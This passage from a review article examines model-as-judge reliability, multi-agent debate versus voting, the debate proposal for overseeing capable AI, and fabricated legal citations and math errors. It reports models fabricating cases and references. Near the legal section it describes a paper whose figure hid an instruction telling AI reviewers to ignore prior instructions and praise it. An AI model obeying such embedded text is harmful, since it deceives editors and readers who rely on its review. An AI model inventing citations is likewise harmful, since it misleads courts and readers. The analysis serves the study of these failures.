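The written explanations were much better than the ratings. GPT-5's justifications covered about 90 percent of the human reviewers' points about what was already known and 86 percent of their points about what was new. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same preference for middle ratings in newer models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and three others failed to correctly identify any idea at either end of the scale.

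Schopf and colleagues suspected that a model's internal activity contains a better judgment than the one it writes. They had open models reason about an idea without giving a numerical rating. When the reasoning ended, a simple classifier trained on human ratings predicted the idea's rating from the model's internal activity. They then inserted the description of that rating into the model's text and let the model write its justification.

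This method beat the best alternative by 22 percent on average, and most of the models now identified some ideas at both extremes. On the benchmark's main measure, which gives each of the five ratings equal weight, scores rose to between 20 and 25 out of 100. Picking ratings at random would score about 18.5, more than any prompted model achieved in either study. So the models' internal activity contains some information that their written ratings lack, but the improved models still judge ideas poorly.

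### Verdicts that change with the prompt

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on ideas submitted to ICLR in 2026, after the judges' training data ended. They paired highly rated papers that reviewers had praised for their originality with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one pass without access to the literature. The judges had to pick the more original idea in each pair.

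One prompt said that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Another asked only which idea was novel. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two prompts on 55.8 percent of the pairs. Its accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the plain question, which it answered correctly less than half the time. Even if some of the labels are wrong, at least one of two different verdicts on the same pair must be wrong.

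Changes to the prompt pushed judges in different directions. When the judges rated human-written ideas one at a time, removing a warning against crediting trivial contributions made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 significantly better and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 significantly worse. Because the bias depends on the model and the wording, a user can't correct for a known bias.

Looking up related papers helps a lot against invented references, but it helped only some of the judges. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which retrieved papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had rightly called a combination of two concepts novel. Given papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients." In another, the judge had correctly called an idea unoriginal, then changed its verdict to novel when the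 retrieved papers didn't contain it. Searching can confirm that a reference exists, but it doesn't settle how much a new combination of known parts is worth. A newer model with unlimited web search did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with five retrieved summaries, and cost ten times as much.

### Questions written by models

Judges may also overrate ideas that models write. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) used Gemini models to reconstruct the research questions behind published computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work that each question built on, and each proposed five questions of its own. In 50 cases, two experts and two model judges decided whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious.

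| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Taking the best of five gives GPT-5.5 an advantage. A judge that ranked all six questions at random would put one of GPT-5.5's five in first place 83 percent of the time, so Gemini's figure alone is weak evidence of a preference. The experts' verdicts are more informative because they went against GPT-5.5, although the two experts agreed with each other in only 60 percent of cases.

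The experts said that many of the model-written questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini specifically about dependence on a single source, its ratings showed the same weakness. On a scale from 0 to 3, where higher means more dependent, GPT-5.5's questions scored 1.35 and the authors' scored 0.47. As when checking proposed errors in a proof, a model judge seems to give a more useful answer to a specific question than to a request for an overall verdict.

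### How original ideas can lose without a penalty

The novelty studies suggest that judges measure originality badly, rather than recognizing it and marking it down. Judges pull the scores of original ideas down toward the middle of the scale, but they also pull those of unoriginal ideas up. They credit model-written questions with an originality that experts do not see, and a change of wording can reverse their verdicts. If they were simply penalizing originality, they would score the most original ideas below ordinary ones under any reasonable prompt.

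The practical effect on an original idea can still be severe. Suppose a judge never gives a 5, and gives a 4 to all 34 of the top-rated ideas in the ICLR test set, all 81 that reviewers rated 4, and half of the 87 they rated 3. Every top idea is in the judge's highest group, but an idea picked at random from that group has only a 21 percent chance of being a top idea. A perfect judge would have given those 34 ideas a 5, separating them from the rest.

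## Experiments with voting and debate

Unlike a reviewer, a second model in a vote or debate gives its own answer. But the group must still settle on the right one, and debate is worse at this than its early results suggested.

### One debate, round by round

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of debate that most later studies copy. The debaters, called agents, all run on the same model. In one example, two agents must find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

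1. The agents answer separately. Agent 1 sets up a wrong equation, tries some values and settles on 225 gems. Agent 2 calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly gets 595.
2. Each agent receives the other's solution and a request to update its own. Agent 1 accepts the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 560. Agent 2 keeps 595.
3. The agents exchange answers again. Agent 1 now agrees with 595, and the debate ends in consensus.

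Debate can also settle a question on which a vote would be tied, and it works best when the right argument is hard to find but easy to recognize. In another example, a cube has a positive whole number on each face, and each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there. The corners add up to 1001, and the question asks for the sum of the faces. The corner total equals the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, and the faces add up to 31. Three agents first gave three different answers, and after one exchange all three chose 31.

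Three ChatGPT agents debating for two rounds reached 81.8 percent accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0 percent for one agent and 69.0 percent for voting. On grade-school mathematics, one agent scored 77 percent, voting 81 and debate 85, but debate's lead over voting was about as large as the margin of error. Debate also used more computation, because each debater wrote at least two answers and each voter wrote one.

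Debate also reduced fabrication. When the agents wrote biographies of computer scientists, accuracy rose from 66.0 to 73.8 percent, partly because they disagreed about facts they were unsure of and left those facts out. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable." Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) found that once a model is confident of an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They used debate to counter this conservatism. In their example, a model is asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. A lone model divides the larger circumference by the smaller, gets 3, reviews its steps and keeps the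 answer. In the debate, an agent instructed to disagree points out that the trip around the large circle adds a turn, which makes 4.

On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.0 percent alone, 27.5 with reflection, 29.5 with voting and 37.0 with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0 percent alone, so using a stronger model helped more than adding debate. Part of the gain from debate may come from the instruction to disagree, which a lone model could also receive.

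### Debate before a judge

In another kind of debate, the agents try to win rather than reach agreement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents state their answers and argue in turns, and a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

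For example, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every relevant fact, but only has to assess the last one in dispute.

The same idea works for a calculation that is too long to check. Suppose Alice states the number of primes up to 2^20 (about a million) and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

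Irving and colleagues prove that in a debate between two perfect players, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one player, the judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The honest player in their scheme could need an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest player needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest player who uses exponentially many.

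Despite these results, debate still requires evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate about an obscure birthday is similar if neither the debaters nor the judge can look it up.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in which the debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judges had not. For each question, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time.

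| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge scored about 92 percent when it could read the story itself. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because persuasion helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. The judges became less accurate when a lone adviser became more persuasive.

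This is strong evidence for having an opponent, but two features of the test helped the judge. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked the ones that matched, so the judge could spot invented ones. Also, one debater always defended the right answer. When two models share a fabrication, neither will argue against it unless instructed to, and even then they may not know the truth.

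### Debate against a simple vote

Debate is more commonly used to make a group of models agree, and later studies compared this use more carefully with voting. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five agents the same questions under several arrangements. In the debates, each agent read the answers of all the others, read those of only some, or relied on a central agent that combined the answers. The debates had two, three or five rounds and ended with a vote. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, with the range across the numbers of rounds.

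| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, each reads all | 70.5–73.8% | 67.6–69.3% |
| Debate, each reads some | 71.6–73.3% | 67.5–69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent | 65.5–66.7% | 56.7–60.9% |

Voting had the best average for both Qwen and Llama. Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beat a single agent, but six of debate's nine averages with Qwen and three of its nine with Llama were below the single agent's. The comparison favored debate by letting it generate more text, since a debater writes again in every round and a voter writes only once.

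Much of voting's lead over debate with Qwen came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and the debates scored between 43 and 84 percent. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2 percent, and a two-round debate in which each model read all the others' answers averaged 73.4 percent. With Llama, voting averaged more than 2 points higher than every debate even when arithmetic was excluded. The results therefore support voting as the default, since it needs less computation, but they do not show that debate is always worse.

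These are small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers also tried a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on two of the tests. With this larger model, voting scored 94.3 percent on grade-school mathematics and the best debate scored 94.0 percent. Both scored 86.7 percent on a test of everyday situations.

### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of an agent's beliefs. The agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading other answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. Let S be the agent's total weight and p its probability of giving the right answer. If it reads n answers whose average chance of being right is also p, its expected probability after the round is

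(S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so p is 60 percent. It then reads five answers. If four are right, p rises to 70 percent, and if only two are right, it falls to 50 percent. On average three are right, so although a single debate can raise or lower p, its average over many debates stays at 60 percent.

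The theorem concerns one agent's belief, but debate can also make a group less accurate than voting alone would. If five independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of them is right 68 percent of the time. If debate leads all five to the same answer while each is still right 60 percent of the time, the group is right only 60 percent of the time, and the gain from voting is lost. Qwen's averages fit this pattern, because the longest debates did no better than one agent. Llama's fit only in part, because some of the gain from voting remained.

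The theorem depends on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore arguments. A proof therefore adds the same weight as a lucky guess, which rules out the way debate solved the cube problem. The theorem shows that debate needs something that favors right answers over wrong ones, but it cannot show that arguments are useless. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which suggests that these small models gained little from each other's arguments.

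The theorem also requires each agent to read agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Under the same updating rule, a weak agent that reads stronger ones should improve, and a strong agent that reads weaker ones should get worse. Choi and colleagues extend the result to unequal agents by showing that a suitable measure of the group's belief is still a martingale.

They also tried to make debates favor correct answers. When an agent that found the right answer always kept it, average accuracy rose above 82 percent, but applying this rule requires knowing the right answer. In a practical substitute, an agent keeps its answer if the majority agrees with it. A two-round debate with this rule averaged 76.3 percent, slightly below voting without a debate.

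### What agents do with each other's answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of reading other agents' responses from the effect of having another try. Ten agents answered and revised over three rounds, then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' responses. In a second condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. In the third, isolated self-correction, each agent reread only its own answer.

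| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

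Isolated self-correction beat debate in every row of the table. Debate was significantly worse than the better of its two alternatives for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because each agent had to read the responses of nine others.

The success of self-correction here is consistent with the disappointing results for self-checking, because ten agents revised separately and then voted. The result shows only that letting the agents talk to each other added nothing to the extra attempts and the vote.

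Agents tended to adopt whichever answer was most common in the previous round. Qwen agents did so 85.5 percent of the time on the hard MMLU questions. Llama teams had at least one agent with the right answer on 69.3 percent of these questions, but the final vote was right on only 45.0 percent. On arithmetic, by contrast, Ministral agents abandoned right answers 70 percent of the time after reading the other agents' responses, often without converging on another answer.

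For Qwen on the hard MMLU questions, agents with a wrong answer switched to the right one 18.9 percent of the time, and agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one 12.9 percent of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna interpret this as a net benefit to individual agents, but the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. If 60 of 100 agents start with the right answer, about 8 of them switch to a wrong answer and about 8 of the other 40 switch to the right one. The gains and losses cancel, as the martingale argument predicts.

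This test was unfavorable to debate because the agents received only about the first 140 tokens of each argument. That is enough for an answer and a short reason, but possibly too little for a chain of steps that could lead another agent to change its answer.

More discussion does not seem to help either. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents based on Llama 3 8B talk for one to ten rounds before voting on questions that require several facts. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, despite an unexplained jump at the tenth. It tended to rise slightly with more agents. Voting is more useful when the agents' answers are independent, and two changes that protect this independence improved performance. Requiring all agents to draft an answer before any discussion raised it by up to 3.3 percent, and restricting communication more tightly raised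 it by up to 7.4 percent.

How a group reaches its decision also affects whether it errs toward fabrication or abstention. Kaesberg and colleagues compared voting with consensus rules, which require agents to agree, on a reading test where the text doesn't answer some of the questions. Voting did better on the answerable questions, while consensus did better on the unanswerable ones, especially when it had to be unanimous. Requiring agreement therefore has much the same effect as using a stricter reviewer.

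### Debating only when it might help

Debate might still help if a system used it only on suitable questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested this in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*. They compared a single answer, three votes, and a debate between two agents with a moderator, limiting each method to 960 generated tokens per question. The questions came from MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, and GSM8K, which covers grade-school mathematics.

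| Test and model | One answer | Three votes | Debate | At least one method right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

Debate won once, voting twice and a single answer once. Debate's win was on MuSiQue, where both methods had the same token limit, but a typical debate used about 420 to 520 tokens and a typical vote 26 to 117. The limit may have hurt debate on GSM8K, where each agent had just 192 tokens for its opening solution. Ministral's low voting score on GSM8K came partly from garbled arithmetic at the higher temperature used to get varied votes.

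The last column shows how much a perfect choice of method would gain, about 14 points on MuSiQue. Hu and colleagues tried a rule that starts a debate only if all three votes differ. It beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. The rule sent only 25 to 31 percent of questions to debate, so it used less compute than debating every question, though more than voting alone.

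Llama's results on MuSiQue explain why the rule gains so little:

| How the three votes fell | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three votes differ, debate is fairly safe because there is rarely a correct answer for it to change. But 31 of the 47 corrections came on questions where at least two votes agreed, including 17 where the vote was unanimous and wrong. Hu and colleagues describe all 31 as unanimous cases, which their table contradicts. When a model repeats the same fabrication, its votes give no sign that a debate is needed, and debating every unanimous answer would make about as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

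The researchers also asked Llama to criticize each unanimous answer and then decide whether to keep it. The model changed all 127 answers. The wording of the request may have caused this, but regardless of the cause, the researchers could not use the self-check to identify the questions on which debate would help.

### Choosing what agents hear

Another approach is to control which answers the agents read. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a filter that passes on the answers that disagree most with each other and with the majority. Suppose two agents answer A and one answers B. The agents that chose A read only the argument for B, while the agent that chose B reads everything. Each agent also sees the last majority answer and a measure of how uncertain each of the others was.

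| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

These averages over six tests are the best recent results for debate toward consensus. The filter gives minority answers more exposure whether they are right or wrong, so it should help only if agents can tell good arguments for unusual answers from bad ones. The gains suggest that even small models sometimes can, contrary to the assumption behind the martingale result. However, the filter and each extra round require more computing, which the table doesn't account for, so a vote with more samples might close some of the gap.

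Mixing different kinds of agents is another way to preserve disagreement, but there is little evidence that it helps in debate. Choi and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. The best debate scored 84.2 percent on medical questions, against 82.4 for voting, but 89.0 percent on grade-school mathematics, against 93.7 for voting. The copies have the same weights, so the roles add no knowledge. Different models could add some, and mixing models did widen the range of solutions in ModeBench. But Liang and colleagues found that when a model judges the debate, it tends to favor the side that runs on the same model as itself.

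### Votes across large models

Most of the recent debate experiments use models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than current frontier models. Larger models may be better at judging arguments, or harder to talk out of a mistake they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) included recent large models, though they voted without debating. Fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access.

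The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5 percent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This agreement violates the independence that the jury theorem requires.

However, this conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged 74.6 percent, and the vote beat 11 of them, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Gemini, the best model, would have been a better choice still, because eleven weaker models can outvote the four strongest.

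At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But each question had four options. If 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right with probability

1 − 0.75^15 = 98.7 percent

The figure is therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge. The five questions that every model missed are more informative. On two of them, the right choice was "both" or "none," but the models preferred an option that named something specific. Adding more models with the same preference would not correct these errors.

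Counting votes differently can correct some of the errors of a majority vote. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. It keeps most of its voting weight if its eight answers agree, and otherwise passes more of that weight to groups with similar reasoning. On one philosophy question, this method overturned a wrong majority of ten groups to six.

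Over 12,032 questions, accuracy rose from 40.7 percent with an ordinary majority vote to 42.2 percent with this method. At least one group voted for the right answer on 44.7 percent of the questions, so the method recovered more than a third of the possible gain. Both methods used the same samples, so the comparison is fairer than in most debate studies, although analyzing the reasoning takes some extra computing. The method can select a minority answer when the samples that support it reach it consistently, but it gives just as much weight to a repeated fabrication.

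### Debate on creative tasks

Convergence is useful when a question has one right answer, but it could be harmful when a user wants many different ideas. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific ideas, argumentative essays, practical problems that need an inventive solution, and creative writing. Five agents wrote and revised their answers over two rounds of debate, and the same model that ran the agents picked the best one. The researchers repeated this process 15 times for each prompt and measured how much the final texts differed.

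Their measure of variety, the Vendi score, is an effective number of different texts:

V = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise text similarities, with each entry divided by the number of texts. Fifteen identical texts score 1, and 15 completely different ones score 15. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 give λ values of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38.

The researchers then changed the debate to preserve variety. Each agent received a fixed thinking style, such as logical, emotional or analogical, and read only the two answers most different from its own. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with quality scored on a 100-point scale.

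| Task | Quality: alone | Quality: debate | Quality: debate with styles | Variety: alone | Variety: debate | Variety: debate with styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | 66.5 | 74.0 | 71.5 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 3.04 |
| Essays | 73.7 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 1.52 | 1.47 | 2.24 |
| Practical problems | 64.2 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| Creative writing | 74.9 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.68 |

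Ordinary debate raised quality on every task and lowered variety slightly. Results were similar for Gemma-3-12B, the other model tested, with the largest loss of variety on scientific ideas, from 2.69 to 2.44. Some losses are no larger than the variation between runs, so the paper's claim that debate "actively suppresses" diversity is stronger than its results support. The low scores for a single model are more striking, since fifteen separate attempts by Qwen at an essay had only about as much variety as one and a half completely different texts.

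Thinking styles and distant peers more than restored the variety on all four tasks. For Qwen's scientific ideas, quality fell by 2.5 points compared with ordinary debate but stayed above that of a single attempt. The debate itself may not have caused the extra variety, because five different instructions would probably produce more varied texts without any discussion. The main comparisons don't include a model working alone with these styles.

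The quality scores may also be unreliable because a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, assigned them. Model judges are poor at recognizing originality, and revision may produce the kind of polished text they favor. Debate also took much more computation, since each session produced 15 texts before the final choice, compared with one for a single attempt. Choosing the best of five unrevised texts raised Qwen's score for scientific ideas by only 0.7 points, so most of the measured improvement came from revision. Readers who didn't know how each text was produced could judge whether revision improved the ideas or only the prose.

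## Evidence from systems in use

Courts, companies and mathematicians have recorded what happens when people rely on models for real work. These records rarely show what a second model changed, because hardly anyone does the same task with and without one. They are also selective, since courts record only the fabrications someone caught, and companies choose which comparisons to publish.

### Citations to cases that do not exist

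A legal citation gives the names of the parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. As with the invented dissertation, the citation for an invented case can include all of these and look exactly like a real one until someone tries to find the case.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such inventions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer relied on ChatGPT. By late December 2025 the database held about 712 decisions, roughly 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 in May 2026 and 2,184 on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. These totals imply fewer than two new decisions a day in 2025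 and about five a day in 2026, with no clear acceleration during 2026.

These figures are not an error rate, because they depend on how many people use AI, how often their opponents look up citations, and whether the judge writes about the problem. With some exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. If a lawyer or a second model removes a fake citation before filing, no court learns of it, so the database leaves out the cases where review worked.

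One of those failures reached a court order. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia dealt with two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones in *Payne v. State*. The database lists both the prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The court vacated the trial court's order, sent the case back, and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. A judge's approval does little to guard against an invented case if nobody looks the case up.

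Giving the model a legal database reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with built-in search still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Three of Charlotin's entries from late April 2026 also list commercial legal research products as the AI tool.

Some reviewers for academic journals may ask a model for help. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction in a figure for any AI reviewer to ignore its earlier instructions and review the paper favorably. The type was tiny and matched the color of the graph. The publisher retracted the paper. A model that reads a text to judge it can mistake part of the text for a command, a risk that a simple program for looking up references does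 not have.

Journals also publish papers with fabricated references. Retraction Watch reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. About one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent paper in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Unlike the court database, the audit gives rates, so a growing number of papers can't by itself explain the increase. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. These tools may have caused the rise, but the audit has no comparison group of papers known to have been written without AI.

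### A product with a built-in reviewer

Microsoft began offering a second model as a reviewer in March 2026, in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that searches for sources and writes long reports. The announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes two arrangements:

- In Critique, one model plans the work, searches and writes a draft. Another checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report is complete, and whether a source supports each key claim. It then writes an improved version. Microsoft's instructions for users specify that GPT writes the draft and Claude does the second pass.
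- In Council, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a full report. A third model summarizes where the reports agree, where they differ, and what each one adds.

Microsoft tested Critique on the benchmark from *DRACO* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which contains 100 research tasks based on requests people had made to Perplexity, a search company. Experts wrote an average of about 39 criteria per task, roughly half of them about factual accuracy. A model judges whether a report meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of the available points, with deductions for faults such as dangerous medical advice.

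Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the benchmark's paper. The standard error was 1.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two products differ in their drafting model, search tools, instructions and probably amount of computation, as well as in whether a second model reviews the draft. Results in the benchmark's paper show how much these other differences can matter:

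| Base model | With standard search and code tools | Inside Perplexity Deep Research | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 67.2 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 70.5 | 10.7 |

Changing the system around the same model moved the score by more than Microsoft's lead. The choice of judge also affects scores. Microsoft reports its lead as 13.88 percent, which implies that Perplexity's system scored about 50 in this comparison, some 20 points below its score in the table. Microsoft used GPT-5.2 as the judge, the strictest of the three tested in the benchmark's paper, while Gemini 3 Pro assigned the scores in the table. All three judges ranked the systems in the paper in the same order, so a stricter judge alone need not change which system wins.

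The way Zhong and colleagues built the benchmark may also have helped Perplexity's competitors. They drew the tasks from requests on which Perplexity's users had seemed dissatisfied. They then sent about 45 percent of the tasks back for revision because Perplexity Deep Research scored above 90 percent on them. This removes easy tasks, but it also favors tasks that are hard for Perplexity in particular.

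Microsoft did publish a more relevant comparison, between Critique and single-model Researcher. With the same judge, Critique scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. It also improved citation quality. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, but not for academic questions or "needle in a haystack" tasks, where results varied widely.

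This is good evidence that the extra pass improved the reports, but not that the reviewer had to be a different model. gauravanand's announcement does not name the model used in the single-model version, and it includes no test in which GPT reviewed and rewrote its own draft. The reviewer in Critique also rewrites the report, so the gain could come from a second round of writing, from Claude's different knowledge, or from Claude being better at these tasks. Separating these causes would require comparing the same GPT drafts unrevised, revised by GPT, and revised by Claude, with the same computing budget for both revisions. A run in which Claude both wrote and revised the reports would also be needed to show whether the pair does better than either model alone.

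### What a proof checker settles

Review is stricter in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, and that the model had attempted about 4,000. The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it attempted. That is an extraordinary rate for open problems, but it would have looked much higher if OpenAI had published only the successes.

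The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. One invented premise can likewise ruin several valid arguments. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The three withdrawals reflect only what people found in a day, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up, so three in 722 should not be read as an error rate.

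None of the withdrawn papers came with code for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. About 45 percent of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms, so a sign error that breaks the argument will normally stop the code from compiling. This check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or whether another model would make the same mistake.

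What Lean cannot settle is whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that n is less than 3, no numbers would meet all the conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

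An expert can spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements rest on far more code. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library to state the conjecture. Code without mistakes can also fail to match the paper it accompanies. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that the check covers the main theorem.

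There is a further gap between the formal proof and the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a wrong proof. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

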